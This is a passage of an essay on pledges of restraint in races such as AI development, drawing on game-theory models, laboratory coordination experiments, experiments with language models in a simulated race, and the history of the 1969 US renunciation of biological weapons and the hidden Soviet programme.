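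The risk that developers accept in a race can also rise step by step. Suppose a developer expects its rival to run a 20% risk of catastrophe. The world would face that 20% even if the developer held back, so it counts only the risk it adds. Running a 25% risk adds 5 points, which may seem acceptable in return for being first. The rival can then reason the same way, starting from 25%. Each increase looks small beside the existing risk, and nobody takes responsibility for the total. Askell and colleagues mention an extreme version, in which a company releases a system that it considers worse than nothing because it thinks a rival's would be worse still.

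A pledge can reverse this if the developer believes it. If the rival's risk falls to 5%, the developer's 25% risk adds 20 percentage points instead of 5, and racing is harder to justify. But the pledge has to come from whoever would otherwise win. If another reckless company is next in line, the developer will compare itself with that company instead.

Some people doubt that AI developers are in this kind of trap. Company leaders would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else, and much of the benefit of AI would reach them even if a rival built it. On this view, they race because they think the danger is small or the benefits are large, and a rival's promise gives them no reason to change their minds. Others reply that a slight lead can still mean large profits instead of bankruptcy, or power instead of dependence on a rival. Both explanations probably hold for some developers. One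 useful test is whether a company supports limits that would bind every developer, including itself. A trapped developer would welcome such limits, while one that thinks the race is worth the risk would not. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that several heads of American AI companies endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, but Aumann's objection applies to endorsements too.

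Fudenberg and Koh's model has two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels of danger, racing is stable but so is "pacing", which means staying level with safety research, as in an assurance game. If the danger is high enough, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

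In one of their examples from this middle range, two level firms that pace permanently each earn 0.4 per unit of current profit, against 0.345 if they race. But a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 if it slows down alone, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. Slowing down alone brings a short period of safety before the rival catches up and the race resumes. The loss is only 1.5%, but that is enough to deter a firm that cares only about profit. The model leaves out harm to the public, and a firm that gave that harm even a little weight might slow down anyway.

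### Promises that wait for others

Whoever pledges first in an assurance game takes a risk. If one of the five developers stops for good and its promise doesn't affect the others, it has a 41% chance of getting 4 and otherwise gets 0. That averages 1.64, compared with 3 from racing. A conditional pledge removes this risk, as long as the developer can see what the others are doing. A developer that promises to stop once the other four do gets 4 if they stop, and keeps racing and gets 3 if they don't.

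A minimum-participation rule does the same for a group. The agreement takes effect only after a certain number of members have joined, as with the ozone treaty. If the five developers set the minimum at five, joining is safe, but any one of them can block the agreement. If they set it at four, each member is sure of three others and sees an 80% chance that the outsider holds back, which is above the 75% it needs. At three, each member faces two outsiders and sees only a 64% chance that both hold back. Joining then makes sense only if the members expect their agreement to persuade the outsiders to hold back. In this example it should, because each outsider would see three firm pledges and an 80% chance that the other outsider holds back, but the members have to trust the outsiders to reason this way.

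The arrangement that supports pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model is also conditional, since each firm paces only as long as the other has and races forever after any breach. This works only if firms detect breaches quickly. Suppose the danger in their example is constant whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research. A firm that keeps the agreement gets 0.4, while a firm that breaks it gets 0.345 if its rival notices at once and 0.417 if the rival never notices, so cheating becomes the better choice once detection takes long enough. A long delay is realistic for AI, because companies can develop models internally for some time before the public sees them. Even if firms detect breaches at once, racing remains stable, so openness makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

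Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about openness. In their two-team race, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the teams know how skilled they are. Their teams choose once and can't respond to each other afterwards, so knowing a rival's skill only helps a team judge how much to cut back on safety. When firms can respond, the same knowledge lets them catch cheats. AI companies release new models often enough that the case where firms can respond seems more realistic, unless one of them is about to gain a lead that nobody can overturn.

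*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds penalties for breaking a promise. In its model, developers repeatedly choose between safe work and unsafe work, which is faster and cheaper but may end in a disaster, and they tend to copy whoever does best. Two developers can agree to work safely, but the agreement holds only if both sign. If one breaks it, the other developer or an outside institution can slow the offender down. When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, developers without an agreement tend to choose unsafe work even though safe work would be better for them as a group. Below that range, the group does better by taking the risk, and above it developers choose safety without any agreement.

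Agreements with penalties made unsafe work rarer in the problem range. The penalties did not apply to developers who openly declined to sign, which was an advantage at low risk, where punishing everyone who took chances would have suppressed useful work. But when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers signed and then broke their word. Two American programmes of industry self-regulation seem to fit this pattern. Askell and her co-authors report that observers generally rate the nuclear industry's programme above the chemical industry's, possibly because a government regulator monitors the nuclear programme and can impose real sanctions.

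In the model, a disaster wipes out the winnings of the developer that took the risk and leaves a careful rival unharmed. This is a serious limitation for harms that a single actor can cause. If one failure would ruin everybody, letting some developers stay outside the agreement is much more dangerous than it is in the model.

Conditional pledges can fail because everyone waits for everyone else. Two companies that each promise to slow down if the other does will both have kept their promise if neither ever slows down. A conditional pledge removes no risk until somebody meets the condition, whereas a unilateral pledge removes its maker's share of the risk even if nobody else joins. The condition may also depend on the developer least likely to meet it, or on the company's own judgement. OpenAI promised in 2018 that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building general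 AI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A company that would rather not stop can always judge its rival insufficiently safety-conscious, and the escape clauses in AI companies' later safety policies allow similar discretion.

An offer to act together can also be insincere. Farrell and Rabin discuss a firm that tells its only competitor, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The firm gains from making the offer even if it plans to cheat, since it profits until the competitor notices. They add that if cheating left the firm sufficiently worse off than having no agreement, the offer would become self-signaling, meaning that only a sincere firm would want to make it. Penalties for breaking a promise therefore discourage insincere actors from making one.

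Agreements that take effect only with wide support may also require very little. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required its members to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels. According to Arce and Sandler, most signatories had already made the cut or were well on the way when they adopted it. A low minimum standard makes it easy to recruit enough members, but the treaty may then change hardly anything.

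One actor can break the deadlock by taking a small unconditional step, such as a short pause or an early inspection, and offering to go further if others respond. The sacrifice must be large enough to deter an insincere actor, but small enough that a sincere one can bear it even if everyone ignores the step. Scholars of international relations dispute whether such a step always exists. Some argue that states must assume the worst about each other whatever signals they receive, but *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* reports laboratory tests in which costly signals affected behaviour in the direction Kydd's theory predicts.

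## Laboratory experiments on going first

Economists have run versions of the dike game in laboratories since the 1980s. The players are usually students, the stakes are small, and nobody can talk unless the experimenter allows it. Hirshleifer expected people to settle on the highest dike that everybody wants. Pairs usually do so in the laboratory, but larger groups usually fail to.

### The lowest number decides

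The standard version comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7, which represents effort. The player's earnings depend on that number and on the lowest number that anyone in the group picks:

Earnings = $0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − $0.10 × (own number)

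| Own number | Lowest is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | | | $0.70 |

Players earn the most when everyone picks 7, and nobody can then gain by picking a lower number. But a player who picks 7 earns only 10 cents if anyone else picks 1, while picking 1 guarantees 70 cents.

Groups of 14 to 16 people played this game for ten rounds. In all seven groups, the lowest number was 1 in every round after the third. Pairs who stayed together did far better, and 12 of 14 reached 7. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* collects the fifth-round results of several such experiments.

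| Players in group | Number of groups | Lowest number was 7 | Lowest was 2 to 6 | Lowest was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The payoffs help explain the collapse. Raising one's number by one costs ten cents and earns 20 cents if everybody else has gone at least as high, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of that is above 50%. In a pair, a player needs just over 50% confidence in the other person. In a group of 16 whose members decide independently, the chances multiply, so a player needs more than 95% confidence in each of the other 15. The chances multiplied in the same way for the five developers in the assurance game.

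Fear of losing money seems to have mattered more than any wish to free ride. When van Huyck and his co-authors removed the cost of picking a number above the group's lowest, players quickly moved to 7. When they restored the cost, the groups fell back to 1, even those that had just succeeded. Familiarity mattered too, because players whose partners kept changing did not coordinate as fixed pairs did.

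In their survey of these experiments, *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) suggest that people have made too much of the early failures. Later groups did better when experimenters raised the reward for success, lowered the cost of effort, or gave players more rounds and smaller steps. The survey concludes that failure is probably the exception, both in laboratories and outside them. That seems too hopeful for large groups with the original payoffs, because several other teams found the same collapse in such groups. But the survey supports the earlier point that changing the payoffs can achieve more than a promise.

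### Taking turns

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the sum, minimum and maximum rules in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and got much better results. When players moved in turn, their behaviour closely matched the theory, which predicts the least free riding under the minimum rule and the most under the maximum rule. When players chose simultaneously, they made only partial progress towards the ideal.

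Group size explains part of the contrast with van Huyck and colleagues, because Harrison and Hirshleifer used pairs, but order of play explains more of it. As with Varian's dike owners, the first player can safely choose a high contribution, provided the second understands that matching it earns the most.

The same reasoning works when more players choose in turn. The last player does best to match the lowest number so far, the one before can foresee this, and so on back to the first, who should pick 7. In two later experiments, three players chose in turn, and both had fewer failures than when players chose simultaneously, though some remained. Players who choose in turn know what those before them have done, but the first of 16 would still have to trust 15 people to respond sensibly.

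Having one player go first can reduce total contributions when the minimum rule doesn't apply. Gächter (2009) reports a two-person game with an ordinary public good in which, in one version, players gave less in total when they moved in turn than when they moved at the same time. Second players were willing to punish a first player who gave too little but unwilling to reward one who gave a lot. Under the minimum rule, a follower doesn't need to feel grateful to match a high contribution, because matching it is also the most profitable response.

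Competition with outsiders may also help. In *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups* (Sheremeta, 2011), teams of three competed for a prize. When each team's result depended on its worst performer, there was almost no free riding. When it depended on the best performer, the players who valued the prize less left most of the work to the one who valued it more.

### Leading by example

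One actor's pledge is closer to an experiment in which one player chooses before the others. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, ran such an experiment with groups of four, using the payoffs of the 1990 game. The other three players saw the leader's number, then chose their own without seeing one another's. In some groups the experimenters chose the leader at random, and in others whoever moved first became the leader.

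Leadership helped a substantial minority of groups, in which the leader picked high numbers, the others followed, and everyone earned more. Most groups still did badly. The average gain was about as large as in the three-player experiments with turns. Leaders who volunteered did no better than leaders chosen at random. Cartwright and his co-authors blame the failures mainly on the leaders.

Their model suggests why leading is hard. A follower who has seen the leader choose 7 depends on only two other people, while the leader depends on three. With these payoffs, and if the others decide independently, the follower needs about 71% confidence in each of the two. The leader needs about 79% confidence in each of the three, the same as every player would need if nobody led, so going first mainly reassures the followers.

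In a group of 16, a leader who picks 7 reduces the confidence that each follower needs in the others only from 95.5% to 95.2%. So almost all of the leader's effect would have to come from changing what followers expect of one another. The leader's choice can do this because every follower sees it and knows that the others have seen it too.

Weber found another way to go first, by starting with a small group and letting it grow. His sessions had 12 people, but only two played at first. The others joined gradually over 22 rounds, on a schedule that everyone knew in advance. In some sessions the newcomers had watched all the earlier results, and in others they had waited in another room. He also ran five sessions in which all 12 played from the beginning.

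No group that began with 12 players got above a lowest number of 1, and neither did any group whose newcomers had not seen the record. Several groups with informed newcomers did, and some kept the lowest number at 7 with all 12 people playing. Weber's explanation is that pairs cooperate easily, and a newcomer who knows the group's history can expect the others to carry on as before. A small club of careful actors might therefore achieve more by admitting members slowly than by asking everyone to join at once. But every newcomer in the experiment gained from matching the group, and nobody could stay outside and undercut it.

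### Saying what one will do

A promise is easier to make than a visible first move, and a promise from only one side seems to have less effect than an exchange of promises. Devetag and Ortmann describe an experiment by Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1992) that used a two-player assurance game. Each player could choose a safe option that paid 800 points whatever the other did, or a risky one that paid 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise. The risky option is worth choosing only if the other player is more than 80% likely to choose it too.

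Without messages, pairs regularly failed to reach the better outcome. When one player could announce a choice, many pairs still failed. When both could send messages, the failures disappeared. This game suits non-binding promises unusually well, because a player who plans to take the safe 800 gains nothing by misleading the other, yet one message still wasn't enough. This is probably because the sender had heard nothing from the receiver, and the receiver couldn't be sure that the sender would trust a silent partner.

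One person's encouragement also seems to be less effective in larger groups. Cartwright and his colleagues mention a weakest-link experiment in which one player read out a prepared statement urging everyone to coordinate. The statement worked in pairs but not in groups of ten.

Groups of ten did much better when everybody made a pledge. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) reports an experiment with 580 students in Vienna. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. The first ten tokens were worth 10 cents each to their owner and the other ten 50 cents each. Every token contributed gave each group member 5 cents. If the group missed a threshold, each member lost €15.

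The weakest-link rule required each of the ten members to contribute at least 15 tokens. The sum rule required 150 tokens from the group in total, so one member could make up for another. Everyone played one round without communication and learned nothing about the result. The experimenters then formed new groups, and each member pledged a contribution and proposed a total for the group. Everyone saw these nonbinding messages before deciding how much to contribute.

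In other versions, the students knew only that the threshold fell within a range. In the wide-range version, it was equally likely to be any whole number from 10 to 20 tokens per student (100 to 200 in total).

| Rule and threshold | Chance of success without pledges | Chance of success with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, known threshold | 30% | 90% |
| Sum, known threshold | 30% | 60% |
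| Weakest link, wide uncertainty | 2% | 15% |
| Sum, wide uncertainty | 37% | 50% |

Pledges helped most under the weakest-link rule with a known threshold, and people also kept them more often in that case. When the threshold was known, 77% of people under the weakest-link rule contributed exactly what they had promised, compared with 52% under the sum rule, where a person might hope that others would make up the difference. Every student who had contributed fewer than 15 tokens in the first weakest-link round pledged more than that in the second. Afterwards, 99% contributed at least 15.

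These groups also had an easier task than the large groups of 1990. Contributing 15 tokens cost a net €2.75 and could save €15, so it was worthwhile if the chance that all nine others would do the same was above about 18%. In the 1990 game, that threshold was 50%. The lower threshold may explain why three of ten groups succeeded even without pledges.

The results show that non-binding promises can work in a group much larger than a pair if everybody makes one and knows how much is needed. But all ten people pledged together, so we can't tell from the results what one pledge is worth.

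### When nobody knows how much is enough

Uncertainty about the threshold did more damage than broken promises. Under the weakest-link rule, average contributions were about the same whether or not people knew the threshold, but a few people gave very little when they didn't know it. About 5% gave nothing and 17% gave fewer than 15 tokens. If 5% of people give nothing, a random group of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one of them. In the experiment, 40% of the groups were certain to fail because at least one member contributed less than the lowest possible threshold.

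Even a narrow range of uncertainty about the threshold, from 14 to 16 tokens, cut the chance of success from 90% to 46%. Under the sum rule, uncertainty made no clear difference, because generous members could make up for the others. Carlsson and colleagues conclude that a known threshold gives people a common target, which matters most when no one can make up for another's shortfall. A pledge to be "careful enough" may therefore be worth less than a pledge to meet a definite standard, even if that standard is imperfect.

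Two earlier experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, both under the sum rule, found that uncertainty about the threshold did great harm there too. Their participants made pledges similar to those in Vienna, but when the threshold was uncertain they contributed only about half of what they had promised. Carlsson and his co-authors suggest a possible explanation: these participants first played five practice rounds with changing partners, which may have taught them that others broke their word. If so, trust in a first promise may be high because nobody has yet seen promises broken.

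### Two companies in a race

A weakest-link player gains nothing by doing less than everyone else, but a company in a technology race may gain a lot by doing less on safety than its rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested this with 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, both chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a company forward one step, and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

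The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. In each round, each company also got 1 point if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, it got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. The winner, but not the loser, then risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

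Suppose that, under these rules, the race lasts nine rounds and a player's rival always plays safe. If the player also plays safe throughout, they tie and the player earns 59 points. Making one unsafe move is enough to win outright. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that move carries only a 10% chance of losing everything, and it raises the player's average earnings to about 99 points. A player who believably promised to stay safe throughout would therefore have given a selfish rival an easy win.

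From the second round on, people chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10% and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had planned in advance to compare the two higher levels, and they found no difference. They had also expected people who liked gambling to take more risks in the race, but choices in a separate betting task didn't predict who would.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of unsafe play in the main analysis. In simpler versions of that analysis, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 2.3, which would raise a player's chance of choosing unsafe from 50% to about 70%. By the same measure, people were more likely to play safe after a rival had done so, even though a safe rival was easier to beat, which suggests that many players were reciprocating.

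This link was weaker in another analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, and it just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of what looks like a reply to the last move may therefore reflect habits that a pair formed early on. The experimenters also didn't assign anyone's moves, so the results don't establish that one player's restraint caused the other's.

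The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had played safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third in one of the two full models (p = 0.048). The other model left out the players' first moves, and its smaller estimate could easily have been chance (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern disappeared or reversed. The experiment therefore gives only modest support to the plausible idea that a trailing rival will respond badly to a leader's pause.

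### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the race against copies of themselves. In the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%.

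People also varied more than any one model did. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of moves, they found 11 common patterns, all of which appeared in people's games. Nearly all of Opus 5's and Sonnet 5's games followed just two, each beginning with both players choosing safe. A model could therefore match the human average and still be a poor substitute for people. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, at 54%, but more than half of its games fitted none of the common patterns.

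The rival's last move best predicted what people and Sonnet 5 would do next. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was how far ahead or behind it was, and for two Gemini models it was the maximum risk. Some models were also given a sentence describing how willing the company's boss was to take risks. Changing that sentence from the most cautious version to the boldest raised their unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

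It is not clear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected earnings correctly only 17% of the time. Results like these are weak evidence of how a company's managers would respond to a rival's pledge. They might be better evidence about races in which the managers leave such choices to AI systems, though changing the instructions could reverse the results.

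### What the games leave out

Players in the race experiment with human participants saw only moves and could not make promises, so the results concern restraint itself, not promises of restraint. The paper suggests that later experiments study commitments, monitoring and liability. In the experiment, as in Han and colleagues' model of voluntary agreements, a setback hurts only the company that took the risk. In the weakest-link games everybody shares the loss, but it is small and no player could want it.

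Large groups failed in the laboratory mainly because people who wanted the same outcome were afraid to rely on one another. Promises and visible examples can reduce that fear, but they help much less in the real world when one actor thinks the danger is imaginary or wants the weapon.

The number of actors may also matter. The race with human participants had only two players. Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five copies of two OpenAI models, and unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of players. But the payoffs also changed with group size, so these races can't isolate the effect of adding a rival. The stakes were also tiny. People who will risk 60 cents on a stranger acting sensibly might not risk a company or a country, though they might also take more care when a mistake could kill people.

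Players in the race experiments also cannot hide cheating, because after every round both see what the other has done and how much risk each has built up. Weber's groups with uninformed newcomers come closest to showing what happens without such a record, and all of them failed. His newcomers at least knew they were missing information, whereas a rival that receives false reports of restraint may think it has seen the whole record.

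## The renunciation of biological weapons

In November 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons without asking any other country to do the same, and it did not keep the right to use them in retaliation. Most earlier promises about germ warfare had been conditional. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons, but many of its members kept the right to use them against anyone who used them first. In 1938 the Soviet defence chief, Kliment Voroshilov, said his country would keep to the ban but was "fully prepared" to use such weapons if an enemy did (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*).

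### What Nixon gave up

President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would renounce lethal biological weapons and all other methods of biological warfare. It would limit its biological warfare research to defensive measures such as vaccines, and the Defense Department would plan how to dispose of its stocks. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, poisons produced by living things. He kept chemical weapons, promising only that the country would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating ones.

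The Nixon administration thought it was giving up little. Officials considered germ weapons slow, hard to control and too dependent on the weather, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled the president saying that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Germ weapons were also much cheaper than nuclear ones, so their spread would have helped weaker states more than the United States. The announcement was also good publicity at a time when many people were criticising the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, although it didn't cover either of them.

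The promise was easy to keep because it required giving up little, but for the same reason it was poor evidence of good faith. A government that planned to continue its weapons program in secret could have made the same speech.

The destruction that followed was harder to fake. Leitenberg writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that it took place in 1971 and 1972 and that the US government converted the weapons facilities to other uses. American and foreign journalists watched the disposal. There was at least one lapse. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that a CIA scientist had kept a small stock of toxins despite Nixon's order. The quantity had no military importance, but the president evidently couldn't be sure that his own government was keeping his promise.

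The pledge's direct benefit was to end one large weapons programme, and with it the chance that somebody would use, steal or accidentally release what it produced. Nobody has a good estimate of that chance. If the administration was right that it would never have used the weapons, most of the benefit came from preventing theft and accidents. That benefit didn't depend on what Moscow did, but the Soviet programme remained and soon grew.

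### From one country's promise to a treaty

Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons in July 1969, four months before Nixon spoke. Diplomats had always negotiated about chemical and biological weapons together, but Britain wanted to deal with the biological ones first. Nixon endorsed the aims of the British draft in his announcement. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, then negotiated the final wording with the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

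Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification. They also give up weapons and equipment for delivering these germs or toxins. Because the ban depends on the purpose, a laboratory may keep a dangerous organism to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon.

The treaty has no inspectors and created no organisation to look into suspicions. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Governments accepted this in 1972 because the Soviet Union disliked intrusive inspections of any kind, and Western governments that saw little military use in the weapons could tolerate some uncertainty about whether others had them.

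Historians differ on how much Nixon's renunciation contributed to the treaty. Some see it as decisive because the British draft had poor prospects while the United States was still making the weapons, and Moscow dropped its objections within about 16 months after it stopped. Others point out that the British proposal came first, and that both Western governments were offering to ban something they no longer valued. Relations between Washington and Moscow were also improving for other reasons, and the Soviet Union gave up very little by signing a treaty that nobody could enforce.

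The renunciation was probably necessary for a treaty as early as 1972, since the United States was unlikely to sign a ban on weapons it was still stockpiling. But the Soviet Union's signature is poor evidence that it had followed the American example. In 1971, the year the Soviet Union accepted the idea of a treaty, its leaders secretly ordered a new weapons programme.

The effect on other countries may have been better. More than 180 states have now joined the treaty. Richard Guthrie, who has followed its meetings for two decades, notes in his series of reports *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) that biological weapons have spread less widely than many people feared, and he gives the treaty much of the credit. That is plausible, but the treaty's effect is hard to separate from the reason Nixon's officials gave for renouncing the weapons, that they weren't very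 useful. The treaty also failed to stop some states that wanted them. Iraq signed in 1972 and later built a weapons programme, and South Africa ran a secret one in the 1980s while a full member.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s, but by the late 1960s the work had stalled. According to Zilinskas, the military command had considered ending it. Then, sometime between 1969 and 1971, the leadership decided to build a much larger programme around new genetic engineering techniques. The secret order of 1971 set up Biopreparat, disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The Soviet Union was therefore already violating the treaty's central provisions when it signed.

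Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants, which worked under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. At its peak the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated any nation has undertaken.

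The treaty made the Soviet programme harder for foreigners to find and for anyone in Moscow to question. Because the programme was about to become illegal, it was more secret than the nuclear programme, and Zilinskas thinks only a few people even within the General Staff knew about it. When researchers later interviewed former Soviet military planners at length about strategy, the words "biology" and "biological" did not appear once in the two volumes of results.

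The programme also had accidents. In the early 1970s, smallpox virus drifted from an open-air weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea and infected a scientist on a passing research ship. She carried it home to the port of Aralsk, where several people died before the authorities contained the outbreak.

### Sverdlovsk, the defectors and the failed inspections

In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and the wind carried them over a residential area and nearby villages. At least 68 people died, according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012). Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, but some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team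 to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip directly downwind of the military compound, which ruled out contaminated meat as the cause.

The treaty gave other members no practical way to settle the question at the time. The United States raised its suspicions with Moscow in 1980 and was told that contaminated meat was to blame. The Soviet military closed the plant and moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The disaster had killed dozens of people in a large city, but the programme continued and outsiders still had no proof that it existed.

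People who had worked in the programme exposed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, went to the United States in 1992. Pasechnik's account led the British and American governments to press the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private. Their experts visited several Biopreparat sites in 1991, where their hosts continued to deny everything. In 1992, 20 years after the Soviet Union had signed the treaty, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, publicly admitted that the offensive programme had broken it and ordered the programme to end.

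In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open sites to one another. Western teams visited some civilian facilities in Russia, and Russian teams visited sites in Britain and the United States, including property of the drug company Pfizer. But the Russians wouldn't open their military laboratories, and they demanded broad access to Western sites in return for further visits. American companies were reluctant to admit foreign officials, and the arrangement collapsed in the mid-1990s.

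Even a leader's confession didn't amount to verification. Three Defence Ministry laboratories stayed closed to outsiders. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, whose history of the Soviet programme is described in the Bangor Daily News, think the laboratories probably still hold strains from it. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have gone back to saying that the Soviet work was purely defensive.

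The people who knew how to make the weapons also remained after Yeltsin's order. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* describes thousands of scientists who lost some or all of their work, and about 50 research and production centres across the former Soviet states whose government funding shrank or vanished. The United States feared that other governments would hire these scientists and paid for some of them to do peaceful research, but it could not gain access to the military laboratories this way.

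### Did Soviet officials believe the Americans?

The Soviet expansion came just after the American renunciation, and there is fairly good evidence that many people in the Soviet programme thought the renunciation was a lie. Every former weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed on the subject had attended compulsory briefings by the KGB, the state security service. The briefers said that the United States had closed its military laboratories but moved its germ weapons work to universities and private companies, so the Soviet Union had to develop such weapons too.

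In August 1972 the Americans let the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, and three colleagues visit former Army facilities that were becoming cancer laboratories. Petrovsky complained that the visit had been superficial. His complaint was fair, because the conversion had barely begun and the building looked much as the Army had left it. A tour of one site also could not have disproved a story about work hidden elsewhere, and by the time of the visit the Soviet leadership had already decided to expand its own biological weapons program.

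American intelligence fed the Soviets false stories suggesting that the United States was secretly making germ weapons after 1969, presumably so that they would waste money. Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon because they believed the United States was doing the same. They say, more cautiously, that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of the anthrax programme. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asks whether American intelligence was being "a little too clever". If this account is right, the president's own intelligence officers were undermining his effort to persuade the world that the country had stopped making germ weapons.

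Other evidence suggests that disbelief was more of an excuse than a cause. Much of the pressure for the new programme came from Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Soviet biology was far behind because the state had suppressed genetics for decades in favour of the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. People remember him saying that the party leadership would never pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but most of the former weapons scientists he interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov was the programme's most influential advocate.

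Ovchinnikov's military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the germ-weapons programme since the 1950s and had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons made it pointless. The American renunciation may have helped those officers, because the United States had given up its programme on much the same grounds. So the pledge may have had some of the influence its supporters hoped for, before Ovchinnikov and Smirnov won the argument. The leaders above them did little to scrutinise the case for germ weapons. Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions, and the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, left most weapons decisions to the Defence Ministry.

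The KGB briefings show what staff were told, which may not be what the leaders believed. Zilinskas thinks the most senior intelligence officials must have known that the Americans had stopped, but didn't necessarily pass this on. Soviet military intelligence exaggerated American strength in many other cases, which helped the generals get money for new weapons. The documents that might settle the matter are still secret, and the scientists who have talked didn't have the clearance to know how the highest officials decided.

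The two explanations are compatible. Ovchinnikov argued that the Americans were likely to use genetic engineering to make new weapons. He didn't have to prove that they were doing so, because Nixon's promise came with no way for his listeners to rule it out. Ambition seems to explain who wanted the programme and why it was so large, while the lack of verification explains why its supporters' main argument was so hard to answer.

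Better access might still have changed few Soviet leaders' minds, because an inspection won't influence a government whose officials have reasons to suppress the findings. Alibek joined a Soviet delegation that toured American sites in December 1991. By his own account, he had believed in the secret American programme until then, and what he saw convinced him that it didn't exist. The official report on the trip stated that it did.

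Believing the American pledge might also have made the Soviet Union more eager to build germ weapons. A state that wants these weapons for their own sake may find them more attractive when its rival has none, as in games where one player gains more by racing if the other holds back. No evidence has emerged that Soviet leaders reasoned this way, and American nuclear weapons gave them a good reason not to use such an advantage. But we can't assume that a verified American pledge would have stopped the Soviet programme.

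### Why it is hard to check

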